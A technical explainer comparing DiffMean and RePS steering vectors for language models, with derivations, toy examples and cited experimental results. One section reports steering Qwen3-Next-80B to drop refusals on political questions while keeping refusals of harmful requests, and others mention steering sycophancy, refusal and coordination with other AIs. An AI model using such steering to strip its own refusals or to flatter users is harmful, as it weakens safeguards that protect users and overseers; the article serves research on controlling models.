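# Difference-of-means and preference-trained steering vectors: how DiffMean and RePS compare in controlling language models

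## Steering vectors and the two ways of obtaining them

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal activations while it runs, to change what it writes. One vector might make a model mention weddings in unrelated answers, and another might make it agree more readily with what the user proposes. Steering leaves the prompt and the model's weights unchanged, and researchers study it as an alternative to putting instructions in the prompt or fine-tuning the weights.

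Difference-of-means (DiffMean) computes the vector without training, by averaging the model's activations over text that contains the wanted concept and subtracting the average over text that lacks it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), which learns the vector by gradient descent from pairs of responses, one with the concept and one without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the first response more likely relative to the second.

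Steering is known for needing little computation, but prompting needs little too. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimated that even a 400-token steering prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. The argument for steering therefore has to be about how well it controls the model, and Wu points in particular to adversarial prompts, which can override a written instruction.

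### What the vector does inside the model

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (1,600 numbers long in GPT-2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019). These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) call this running sum the residual stream, citing *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) for the term. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

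Since the stream is already a sum, steering only has to add one more term. Write h for the residual stream at one token and one layer, v for the steering vector, and α for the steering factor, the number that sets the strength. The intervention is

h → h + αv

and a negative α pushes the other way. As Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, describe it, the model computes all subsequent components and tokens from the shifted values. The remaining layers process the shifted vector, and the attention steps of later tokens read from it. Once the shift has changed a single generated word, that word also becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

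The size of α means little by itself, because the vectors it multiplies differ in length and the activations they are added to differ in size. Turner and colleagues typically use values below 15. In the RePS experiments, Wu and colleagues use values up to 50 on Google's Gemma-2 models and up to 400 on Gemma-3.

Researchers also differ on where they add the vector. Most try several layers and choose one. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested every layer of the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours. They add the vector at every token after the user's prompt, whereas the RePS experiments also add it at every prompt token.

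### Topics, behaviours and suppression

Adding a steering vector can serve different purposes. The simplest is to insert a topic, where success is easy to see because the vocabulary changes. Turner and colleagues built a vector from the word "weddings" and injected it into GPT-2-XL. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without steering.

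Changing a behaviour is a different kind of task. Panickssery and colleagues steered Llama 2 on traits including refusal (declining a request) and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of merit). In one example, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When they added the sycophancy vector at a factor of 2, the model called this a great idea. When they subtracted it at the same strength, the model declined to recommend the diet and explained why. Both replies are about dessert, so counting words would miss the effect, and a judge has to assess each reply's stance.

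Suppression uses a negative factor to keep a topic or behaviour out of a model's answers. A vector that inserts a topic well may still suppress it poorly, so suppression needs its own test. A model asked about fixed assets will not normally mention enzymes, so their absence from the answer does not show that suppression worked. Wu and colleagues therefore rewrote the test prompts to call for the concept, then scored how well the answers avoided it.

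### One instruction, two answers

The appendix of the RePS paper contains a training pair that illustrates the data available to each method. The instruction is "What is a Fixed asset in finance?" and the concept to insert is "terms related to biochemical compounds and their effects".

The steered response likens a fixed asset to a complex compound such as a protein structure. It compares the asset's role in operations to enzymes catalysing reactions, and its long life to that of nucleic acids. The neutral response gives the textbook definition of fixed assets as long-term assets, such as property and machinery, that a company owns and uses to generate revenue, and that appear on the balance sheet and lose value through depreciation. The steered response is a worse definition because it never mentions the balance sheet or depreciation, so the text that the vector is meant to reproduce is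 already somewhat less useful.

DiffMean computes a steering vector from the model's activations on such data. The researcher runs the model on the instruction and the steered response, records h at every token at the chosen layer, and averages these activations. The researcher then does the same for the neutral text and subtracts the second average from the first to get the vector. Finance content that occurs on both sides tends to cancel, leaving whatever differs on average between them. The procedure does not use the model's next-token probabilities or test whether adding the vector will produce sentences about enzymes.

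RePS trains the steering vector v using the probabilities the model assigns to a steered response and a neutral one. The training program adds αv to the residual stream while the model processes the instruction and the steered response, and records the probability of each token in that response. It does the same for the neutral response. The loss falls as the steered response becomes more probable relative to the neutral one. Backpropagation through the layers above the intervention then computes how each number in v should change to reduce the loss. Because the intervention adds αv, the gradient on v is α times the gradient at the residual stream. A second term in the loss favors the neutral response when the program removes the direction of v from the activations. The model's weights stay frozen, and training takes five to eight minutes per concept.

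The two methods have used less similar data in practice than in the example. The benchmark in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering on 500 concepts for each of four combinations of model and layer. For each concept, it gives DiffMean 72 texts with the concept and 72 without. The texts without the concept are the model's ordinary answers to other instructions, and all concepts share them. DiffMean does not average the neutral response about fixed assets there. Wu and colleagues generated such responses later, for RePS, because a preference loss needs two answers to the same instruction.

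In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that it matters that DiffMean ignores what the model goes on to write. They give the example of a wealth-seeking vector, computed from multiple-choice questions by averaging activations at the answer letter. In the prompt, someone has found buried gold and asks whether to (A) keep it secretly or (B) tell the authorities. When Cao and colleagues appended "(A)" and applied the vector, Llama 2 went on to write that it could not recommend claiming the wealth without telling anyone. They conclude that the activation at the letter may misrepresent the behaviour that the letter stands for.

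This is one published example, and it applies most directly to vectors taken from a single letter. Averaging over whole responses weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because the activations still come from text that another model wrote.

Im and Li give the best theoretical argument for DiffMean. They prove that adding the mean of the paired differences to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive counterparts, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. In their tests, this vector also beat vectors from principal component analysis and from a classifier on most of seven behaviours. But the proof only concerns distance between activations, and the tests included no vectors trained on the model's output probabilities, so neither shows whether such a vector would steer better.

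### Where the two families come from

The averaging family starts with Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the activations at one layer, and added the scaled difference while the model continued a new prompt. A single pair gives a noisy vector, and Panickssery and colleagues note that the technique did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts. Their contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs of multiple-choice questions, identical except for the answer letter at the end, and takes the activation at that letter. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) justifies this late position on the grounds that self-attention has by then brought in information from all the earlier context. *Improving Activation Steering in Language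 Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) instead subtracts the average activation over a sample of general training text, so the method needs no opposite examples. The AxBench version of DiffMean, also in this family, averages over every token of its positive and negative texts.

The learned family is slightly older. Subramani, Suresh and Peters, in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), froze a small GPT-2 model and used gradient descent to find a vector that made it reproduce a given sentence, so every sentence needed its own optimisation. AxBench includes a more general version that trains one vector to make many responses containing a concept more likely. This language-modelling objective uses no rejected responses. The use of rejected responses came from work on fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), showed how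 to train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without reinforcement learning; their method, DPO, measures progress against a frozen reference model. Cao and colleagues applied this loss to steering in bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which trains only the vector and alternates at random between adding and subtracting it. Meng, Xia and Chen, in *SimPO* (2024), removed the reference model from preference fine-tuning and scored each answer by its average log-probability per token. RePS combines the two-way training of BiPO with the reference-free scoring of SimPO. Wu and colleagues explain that they dropped the reference model because the original model assigns a very low probability to, for example, an answer about enzymes to a question about finance, so a loss that keeps the steered model close to the original works against steering.

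### What counts as reliable control

Reliable control has four measurable parts: the average effect on the output, the consistency of that effect across inputs, the quality of the steered text, and the amount of tuning each new concept needs.

To measure the average effect, AxBench has a language model rate each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it incorporates the concept. Studies of behaviour use other scales. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate free-form answers from 1 to 10 for the target trait, and on multiple-choice questions they recorded the probability of the answer that matched the trait.

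A vector that changes the model's behaviour a little on every prompt can have the same average effect as one that changes it a lot on half of them, but only the first is dependable. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) gives a reason to expect uneven effects from CAA, which adds the same amount whether or not the behaviour is already present, so the steering factor alone does not determine how the steered model behaves. Im and Li similarly caution, in discussing their theorem, that the vector with the smallest average error may still suit particular inputs badly. Consistency therefore has to be measured separately, for example by the spread of effects across prompts and the share of prompts on which steering backfires.

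Quality matters because steering can easily be made stronger at its expense. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of their multipliers because large ones degraded the text. AxBench adds two more ratings from 0 to 2, one for how well the response relates to the instruction and one for fluency, and takes the harmonic mean of all three as the overall score. One low rating reduces this score sharply. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, while a response that mentions enzymes throughout but ignores the question (2, 0 and 2) gets 0. Steering can also harm performance on other tasks, so Panickssery and colleagues ran the steered model on MMLU, a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects, and found no significant change.

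Both methods require choosing a layer and a steering factor. RePS also needs a learning rate, a batch size and a number of training passes. Wu and colleagues chose these settings once per model and type of intervention, from 72 trial configurations on the smaller Gemma models. They searched on only three concepts, including the biochemical compounds from the example, and used the same settings for the rest.

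AxBench selects the steering factor separately for each concept. The experimenter generates responses to ten instructions at each factor, uses five of the instructions to find the best factor, and reports the score on the other five. The RePS experiments on Gemma-2 use 14 factors, so the selection requires 70 judged responses per concept. A user who cannot carry out this selection should expect a lower score than the benchmark reports.

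## How DiffMean computes a direction from averages

DiffMean subtracts the model's average activation on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Call the texts with the concept D₊ and those without it D₋, and write a(x) for the activation at the chosen layer on text x. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula as

u = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(x) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(x) over D₋

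or u = μ₊ − μ₋ for short. Many implementations then divide u by its length to get a unit vector v, so that the steering factor α in h → h + αv is the distance the activation moves. The division discards the natural scale of u. Adding u itself, once, carries the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one.

Some behaviours have no obvious opposite to collect. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, a common workaround is to use the full dataset, including the positives, as the negative set D₋. This shortens the vector but doesn't change its direction. If positives make up a fraction p of the dataset, its average is pμ₊ + (1−p)μ₋, and subtracting that from μ₊ leaves (1−p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

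### A case in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The first measures how much a text is about enzymes, and the second measures how formal its style is. The two positive texts have activations (3,1) and (5,1), and the two negative texts have (1,1) and (1,−1).

The positive average is (4,1) and the negative average is (1,0), so the difference is (3,1). Its length is √10, about 3.16, and dividing by that gives the unit vector (0.95, 0.32).

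The researcher wanted a direction for enzyme content, but the result also includes some formality because both positive texts happen to be formal and only one of the negatives is. Steering with it adds one unit of formal style for every three units of enzyme content. Changing the steering factor doesn't change this ratio, since it multiplies both coordinates equally. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help either, because averaging removes differences that vary randomly from text to text, and this one is systematic. A better negative set would help. If the second negative had also been formal, at (1,1), the difference would have been (3,0).

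### What the calculation costs

DiffMean requires only forward passes. The program computes no gradients, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate results that backpropagation requires, and each pass can stop at the chosen layer. For each set, the program keeps a running sum and a count of the activations. Recording several layers in the same pass gives a candidate vector for each layer with almost no extra computation.

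Because AxBench's concepts share their negative texts, each additional concept takes only 72 more passes over short texts. Writing the texts and choosing the steering factor are likely to take more work than computing the vector.

### Which tokens enter the average

A 200-token text produces 200 activations at the chosen layer, and the formula doesn't specify which of them a(x) refers to. AxBench uses all of them. That suits a concept that runs through a whole response, and it matches the way AxBench later adds the vector at every token. But the average then includes many commas and function words, where the activations may barely reflect the concept. If the program pools all tokens before averaging, a 300-token text also counts ten times as much as a 30-token one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this unequal weighting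 by averaging within each text first.

CAA uses only the activations at the answer letter. The two prompts in a pair are otherwise identical, so subtracting their activations cancels out topic and style. The effect of the letter itself averages out only if "A" is the wanted answer about as often as "B".

Researchers studying refusal usually take activations from the tokens that follow the user's instruction. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) use the last of these, the final token of the chat formatting before the model writes its first word. They average the activations separately for prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. Neither average includes response text, so who wrote the responses can't affect the direction. The subject of the prompts can still matter a great deal, as their results illustrate.

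### Weighted and ridge-regularised versions

García-Ferrero and colleagues wanted Qwen3-Next-80B, a Chinese reasoning model, to stop refusing political questions but still refuse harmful ones. They compared the plain mean difference with three modified versions.

The weighted version, adapted from earlier work, gives more influence to clear examples. It samples five answers to each prompt, has a judge model classify each answer as a refusal or not, and combines the classifications into a score between −1 and 1. A prompt that the model always refuses counts for more than one it refuses half the time.

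The ridge version changes the direction by taking into account how activations vary within a class:

v ∝ (Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋)

Here Σ₋ is the covariance matrix of the negative activations, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that keeps the inverse stable. Multiplying by the inverse shrinks the difference along directions in which the negative texts vary widely. As λ grows, the direction approaches that of the plain mean difference. The fourth version combines the weights with the ridge correction.

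Whether the correction helps depends on which features vary most within the class. Suppose the difference is again (3,1), ignoring λ. If style has a within-class variance of 4 and enzyme content has a variance of 1, the corrected vector is (3, 0.25), which is almost all enzyme content. If the variances are swapped, the vector is (0.75, 1), and steering with it would change style more than enzyme content.

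García-Ferrero and colleagues computed all four versions on two datasets. The first contrasts 579 sensitive questions about Chinese politics with 562 general questions about China. The second adds more sensitive questions and a large set of harmless prompts, including code, mathematics and everyday conversation. Before steering, the model refused 92% of the political test questions and 99% of the harmful requests. In the table, lower numbers are better for political questions and higher numbers are better for harmful requests.

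| Version | Political refusals, China-only data | Harmful refusals, China-only data | Political refusals, mixed data | Harmful refusals, mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 33% | 81% | 59% | 92% |
| Ridge | 27% | 82% | 67% | 87% |
| Weighted | 55% | 91% | 34% | 84% |
| Weighted ridge | 47% | 90% | 24% | 99% |

The two unweighted versions remove more political refusals when both sides of the contrast concern China, while the two weighted versions remove more on the mixed data. The plain mean difference is much less effective on the mixed data, even though the automatic search gave it twice the steering coefficient. A plausible reason is that questions about China differ from code and arithmetic in many ways besides refusal, and the average includes all of those differences.

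The versions are hard to compare directly because the search chose the strength and number of layers separately for each, from 4 layers for the plain mean difference to 16 for the weighted ridge vector on the mixed data. The weights may explain more of the weighted versions' success than the neutral reference point that García-Ferrero and colleagues credit, which is the average activation on borderline prompts. Their weighted ridge formula subtracts this point from both class averages, so it cancels out of the difference between them.

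### Why a better detector can be a worse steering vector

The ridge formula resembles Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard way to build a linear probe, which is a direction for detecting a concept. An activation's score is its dot product with the probe, and a good probe gives higher scores to texts with the concept. Fisher's discriminant is w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where Σ_W is the within-class covariance pooled over both classes.

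DiffMean leaves out Σ_W. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the two directions agree when both classes have the same spherical covariance, with activations spread equally in every direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) likewise relies on a regime where the two directions are strongly correlated, so that it can use one to study the other theoretically.

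In real models, the discriminant and the mean difference can be far apart. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions between the two, using a ridge formula with the pooled covariance in which raising λ moves the direction from the discriminant toward the mean difference. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Ignoring covariance made detection much worse in these tests. With the best probe, a random text with the concept scored higher than a random text without it 96 to 98% of the time. With the mean difference, this fell to between 60 and 89%, where guessing would give 50%.

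The order changed for steering. Sadeghi and Becker set the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. This kept a direction from scoring higher just because it disturbed the model more. On truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did. On sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27 to 56% better. That gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third when the researchers computed and tested the directions on matching texts.

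A small example shows how the best probe for a concept can differ from the mean difference. Suppose the activation is (z + n, n), where z is the strength of the concept and n is unrelated noise. The best probe for reading z is (1,−1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise. The mean difference, which captures how activations shift when the concept is present, points along (1,0) because the concept changes only the first coordinate. Adding (1,−1) to the activation would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept never does. Sadeghi and Becker show more generally that multiplying Fisher's discriminant by the overall covariance of the activations gives the mean difference.

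In their results, steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average within-class variance per dimension, where the formula is already close to the plain mean difference. This variance is about 0.01 in their Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. García-Ferrero and colleagues fix λ at 0.01, which would give a moderate correction in Llama and an almost full one in Gemma.

All this evidence comes from one family of closed-form directions, with activations read at the last token of each text. It supports preferring the mean difference to a probe, but it doesn't show how either compares with a vector trained on the model's outputs, which is what RePS produces.

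### Two arguments for the mean difference

In EleutherAI's *diff in means*, Nora Belrose makes a worst-case argument. Suppose the model computes the concept as a linear function of its activations, with coefficients β. Moving the activation one unit along a direction v changes the function's output by v·β. If the researcher knew β, it would be the best direction to use. Belrose supposes that the researcher doesn't know β, and that the labels may be wrong or describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses. Her only assumption about β is that the function's output predicts the labels better than a constant guess would.

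She proves that every β of this kind has a positive dot product with μ₊ − μ₋, so adding the mean difference always raises the reading. Any other direction fails to do so for some β. In the two-dimensional case, β = (−1, 4) satisfies the assumption, since its dot product with (3, 1) is 1, but steering along (1, 0), the pure enzyme direction, would lower this model's reading.

The argument protects against a mislabelled concept, but only by treating every systematic difference between the classes as possibly the real concept. If the model reads enzyme content from the first coordinate alone, (1,0) is the better vector and the style component is unnecessary. The guarantee also covers only the sign of the effect, which could be tiny because a reading that barely depends on the mean difference still qualifies. Finally, the proof concerns a single linear reading, while a real model passes the shifted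 activation through many nonlinear layers before it produces a word.

Im and Li start from paired examples, and their theorem, that the mean of the paired differences brings negatives closest to their positives, follows from a short calculation. Write d for the difference between a positive activation and its negative partner, and m for the mean of these differences. For any steering vector v,

average of ‖d − v‖² = average of ‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖²

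Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m. The theorem applies when the goal is closeness between activations, and it requires little more than finite averages.

The other term is the error that remains after the best fixed shift. If the negatives (1,1) and (1,−1) are paired with (3,1) and (5,1), the best fixed shift is (3,1). It moves the negatives to (4,2) and (4,0), each √2 from its partner. An exact match would take a smaller shift, (2,0), for the first and a larger one, (4,2), for the second.

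Im and Li also explain why training a classifier on the same activations can do worse. In an idealised dataset where every positive equals its negative plus one fixed vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly. A classifier that starts at zero takes its first gradient step close to that vector's direction, but later steps can turn away from it, especially when there are few examples. In their multiple-choice tests on Llama 2, the answer showing refusal had an average probability of 88% with the mean difference and 79% with the classifier's vector. For willingness to coordinate with other AIs, the figures were 69% and 42%.

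### What else differs between AxBench's two sets

Both arguments take the classes as given, so neither protects against a poor choice of texts. In AxBench, the positives and negatives answer different instructions and come from different models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the positives, and the model that the vector will steer wrote the negatives. DiffMean therefore subtracts the average for one model's texts from the average for the other's. Any feature of GPT-4o-mini's writing that Gemma's lacks, such as a typical opening, length or list format, could enter the vector along with the concept of enzymes. So could the subjects of the instructions, if those on the positive side happen to be similar.

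The claim that authorship affects the vector is an inference from the design of the data, but Xenos and colleagues tested the effect of topic directly on ten AxBench concepts. They sorted the instructions into five topic groups and built two datasets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single group. They computed vectors by subtracting the average over all concept classes from the average for the target concept, a variant of DiffMean that they call grand-mean centring.

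On the skewed data, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, which means that direction accounted for about 72% of the vector's squared length. The overall score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When Xenos and colleagues removed the topic component from the same vector, the score rose to 0.583, which strongly suggests that the topic caused the loss. However, the skew was deliberate and severe, and the figures are not for plain DiffMean. They show that a topic imbalance can badly damage an averaged vector, but they don't measure how much imbalance AxBench's own data contain.

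The same work provides indirect evidence about authorship. Suppose GPT-4o-mini's habits shift every positive average by the same vector s. Plain DiffMean then includes all of s in every concept's vector, since the shared negatives do not contain it. With 50 concepts and one negative class, the overall average contains 50/51 of s, so grand-mean centring, which subtracts that average, leaves only 1/51. Xenos and colleagues found that grand-mean centring beat the plain difference of means on AxBench in all three models they tried, as one would expect if authorship affects the vectors. But centring also removes anything else the concept texts have in common, including the strained way they work an unrelated subject into an answer, so the result doesn't establish that authorship is the cause.

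Their full method keeps only the parts of the vector along which activations for the target concept vary more than activations for other concepts. Applying this filter to the plain difference of means raised its AxBench score by 0.28 to 0.36 points. Part of the gain may come from the filter's two extra settings, which they tune for each concept. Even so, the result suggests that plain DiffMean vectors contain a good deal that makes steering worse. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reaches a similar view by splitting DiffMean vectors into components, which generally had more consistent meanings than the whole vectors. It presents this as an existence proof and does not claim that every component is interpretable.

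Confounds of this kind come from the contrast, so a different formula won't necessarily remove them. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies a task in which a model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The paper contrasts cases the model got right with cases it got wrong. Most of the errors fell under one of the two answers, so the vector captured a preference for one answer instead of sound reasoning. A vector from principal component analysis had the same fault, and reduced accuracy to 44.2% on the cases where the statement does follow. One remedy the paper proposes is to balance the right and wrong cases within each answer before averaging.

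The equivalent for AxBench would be to have one author write two responses to each instruction, one with the concept and one without. The effects of topic and authorship would then largely cancel when the averages are subtracted, and DiffMean would still need only forward passes.

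## How RePS trains a direction from pairs of responses

For each concept, RePS trains on 72 pairs of responses. Each pair has a steered response from AxBench and a neutral response that Wu and colleagues generated for the same instruction.

This pairing controls for topic but not for which model wrote the response. GPT-4o-mini still writes the steered responses, while the model under study writes the neutral ones. The command that Wu and colleagues published for generating pairs loads Gemma-2-2B. In one pair, the instruction asks for minor houses in the fantasy series *A Song of Ice and Fire*, and the concept is online gambling. The steered response is a paragraph that compares four of the houses to things such as slot machines and roulette chips. The neutral response is a bare list of ten names. A vector that only made the model write paragraphs instead of lists would reduce the loss on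 this pair. Wu and colleagues say they have not yet explored generating the training examples with the steered model itself.

The training instructions can also be a poor match for the test instructions. AxBench's concepts come from general text, code and mathematics, and each concept's training instructions come from the same field. Those for a mathematical concept come from datasets such as GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, but the test instructions are general requests. Steering scores differed considerably between the three fields. For the Gemma-3 models, Wu and colleagues drew all the training instructions from the general pool instead, so the vectors for the two model families come from somewhat different data.

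### Training on the steered response alone

The losses are easiest to compare on a single pair of responses, here with illustrative values. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. It is negative, and lower for less likely responses.

| | Tokens | Total without the vector | Total with the vector | Average without | Average with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
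| Steered response | 100 | −260 | −180 | −2.6 | −1.8 |
| Neutral response | 50 | −60 | −70 | −1.2 | −1.4 |

An average of −2.6 means that a typical token has a probability of about 7%, and −1.8 raises this to about 17%. For the neutral response, the probability per token falls from 30% to 25%. The vector has changed both probabilities as intended, but the neutral response is still more likely.

The language-modelling objective uses only the first row. Write x for the instruction, yᶜ for the steered response, y for the neutral one, and p₊ for the model's probabilities when the program adds αv. The loss is

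L = −log p₊(yᶜ | x)

The program computes this token by token. At each position, it gives the model the preceding words of the steered response, even if the model would have written different ones. In the example, the loss falls from 260 to 180, or from 2.6 to 1.8 per token.

The language-modelling loss leaves out the neutral response, so anything that makes the steered response more likely reduces it. If a vector raised the log-probability of every token in both responses by 0.1, perhaps by making financial vocabulary more likely, this loss would fall by 0.1 per token even though the vector did nothing to favour enzymes. A loss based on the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities would not change, which is the reason to include a rejected response.

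Training a vector v in the residual stream also differs from training a bias, a fixed vector that many models already add inside each layer. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the gradient for v is the residual-stream gradient multiplied by α. The layer's weights transform the gradient for the bias, so training generally moves the bias in a different direction.

### The reference model in BiPO

BiPO measures how far the vector has shifted each response from its original probability. Write p for the probabilities of the unsteered model, which serves as the reference, and leave out x for brevity:

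Δ = [log p₊(yᶜ) − log p(yᶜ)] − [log p₊(y) − log p(y)]

L = −log σ(dβΔ)

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The direction d is +1 when the program adds the vector and −1 when it subtracts it. Subtracting the vector swaps the preferred and rejected responses. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which controls how far the steered model may depart from the reference.

In the example, the steered response has gained 80 and the neutral response has lost 10, so Δ is 90. With d = 1, the loss is −log σ(9), or about 0.0001, down from 0.69 before training. Further training on this pair would barely change the vector, even though the steered response is still less likely than the neutral one, with a total log-probability of −180 against −70.

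Training would stall because the gradient contains the factor σ(−βΔ), which falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.0001 once Δ reaches 90. The steered response starts 200 behind the neutral one, and by the time the vector has closed 30 of that gap, the factor is down to a tenth of its starting value.

Wu and colleagues dropped the reference model because it discourages steering toward responses that are unlikely under the original model. They suggest that this is why BiPO fails when the intended change is drastic, and they cite work in which BiPO was less effective on Gemini, Google's large production model.

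They present this as a hypothesis, and their experiments don't test it on its own. They kept β at 0.1 throughout, although a smaller value would let training continue for longer. At β = 0.01, the gradient factor in the example would still be 0.29. They also trained the BiPO vectors at a steering factor of 1, while they trained the vectors for the other two objectives at factors of up to 20 on Gemma-2. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that training at a factor of 1 fails to produce effective vectors even without a reference model. The reference model may therefore explain only part of why BiPO scores far below RePS on AxBench.

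### Averages instead of a reference

SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant, instead of comparing it with a reference. It uses the average because each additional token lowers the total, which puts longer responses at a disadvantage. In the example, the totals with the vector are 110 apart, but the steered response is twice as long. The averages, −1.8 and −1.4, are only 0.4 apart.

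With a constant of 1, a loss on this difference is −log σ(−1.8 + 1.4), or 0.91, down from 1.62 without the vector. The loss remains substantial because the model still prefers the neutral response, a problem that BiPO's loss did not capture.

Meng and colleagues showed that this works well for fine-tuning. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality, without making the responses much longer. But fine-tuning for chat quality trains a model to give answers that people already like, so these results are little evidence of how well it works for deliberately strange ones.

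Dropping the reference model also saves memory in fine-tuning, where it would otherwise be a second copy of the model. Steering doesn't need a second copy, since the reference is the same frozen model with the vector switched off. RePS drops the reference because of what the loss measures.

### The two halves of the loss

RePS applies a SimPO-style comparison twice to each pair. In the positive half, the program adds αv, and the steered response should win. In the negative half, it removes the direction of v from the activations, and the neutral response should win. Write p₀ for the model's probabilities after this removal, and |y| for the number of tokens in y. The reward function in the appendix of Wu and colleagues gives

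Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|yᶜ|) log p₊(yᶜ) − (1/|y|) log p₊(y)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log p₀(y) − (1/|yᶜ|) log p₀(yᶜ)

L = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

The weights β⁺ and β⁻ multiply the response that should win in each half:

β⁺ = max(log p(y) − log p(yᶜ), 1)

β⁻ = max(log p(yᶜ) − log p(y), 1)

Both weights depend on the unsteered model, so RePS is not entirely free of a reference. But they are fixed for each pair and don't measure how far the vector has moved the model. The unsteered model nearly always assigns the steered response a lower probability, so β⁻ is usually 1. β⁺ is greater than 1 whenever the gap between the responses is greater than 1.

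The removal, which Wu and colleagues call the null intervention, is

h → h − [max(h·v, 0)/‖v‖²] v

The dot product h·v shows how far the activation h already points along v. If it is positive, the program subtracts the component of h along v. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional case, v is (3,1). An activation of (4,2) has a dot product of 14 with v, and the squared length of v is 10, so the program subtracts 1.4 times v and leaves (−0.2, 0.6), which has no component along v. An activation of (−1,1) has a dot product of −2 with v, so the program doesn't change it.

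Wu and colleagues adapted this removal from Dominic Widdows, who in 2003 proposed orthogonal projection to represent negation in searches with word vectors. BiPO's subtraction, by contrast, moves every activation by the same amount whether or not the concept is present. The removal also doesn't depend on the steering factor or the length of v, so the negative half can change only the vector's direction. Wu and colleagues use the removal only in training, and suppress a concept in a finished model with a negative steering factor.

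Early in training, v has little to do with the concept, so removing it should hardly affect the model. The averages would then be close to the unsteered model's, −1.2 for the neutral response and −2.6 for the steered one. That makes Δ⁻ about 1.4 and the negative loss about 0.22, so this half of the objective is nearly met before v represents the concept.

Removing v can reduce the loss further mainly by making the steered response less likely. As the model processes a text about enzymes, its activations are likely to represent that subject. If v captures this representation, removing it makes the next mention of enzymes less likely. The negative half of the loss should therefore favour directions the model uses to represent the concept, whereas the positive half favours any direction that produces the right words when added. This follows from the form of the loss, but Wu and colleagues don't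 test it separately.

### How heavily the steered response counts

β⁺ is meant to give more weight to steered responses to which the original model assigns low probability. Its size strongly affects what RePS does. The paper's printed formula for β⁺ doesn't divide either log-probability by length, so in the example β⁺ is −60 + 260 = 200. Dividing by length would give −1.2 + 2.6 = 1.4.

With the averaged version,

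Δ⁺ = 1.4 × (−1.8) + 1.4 = −1.12

and the positive loss is about 1.40. Because log-probabilities are negative, a weight above 1 lowers the score of the steered response. The vector therefore has to do more than make the two responses equally likely. With the neutral average at −1.4, Δ⁺ reaches zero only when the steered average rises to −1.0. The neutral response still plays a real part, with about 70% of the weight of the steered one.

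With the summed version,

Δ⁺ = 200 × (−1.8) + 1.4 = −358.6

and the positive loss is about 359. For numbers this large, −log σ(Δ⁺) is practically equal to −Δ⁺, so the loss is 200 times the average language-modelling loss on the steered response, minus a small term for the neutral one. Δ⁺ would reach zero only if the steered tokens had a typical probability of 99.3%, which will not happen with ordinary text. The comparison between the responses then has almost no effect, and RePS nearly reduces to weighted language modelling.

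| Loss on the example pair | Without the vector | With the vector | Weight of steered to neutral average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, per token | 2.6 | 1.8 | steered only |
| BiPO, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.0001 | 2 : 1 |
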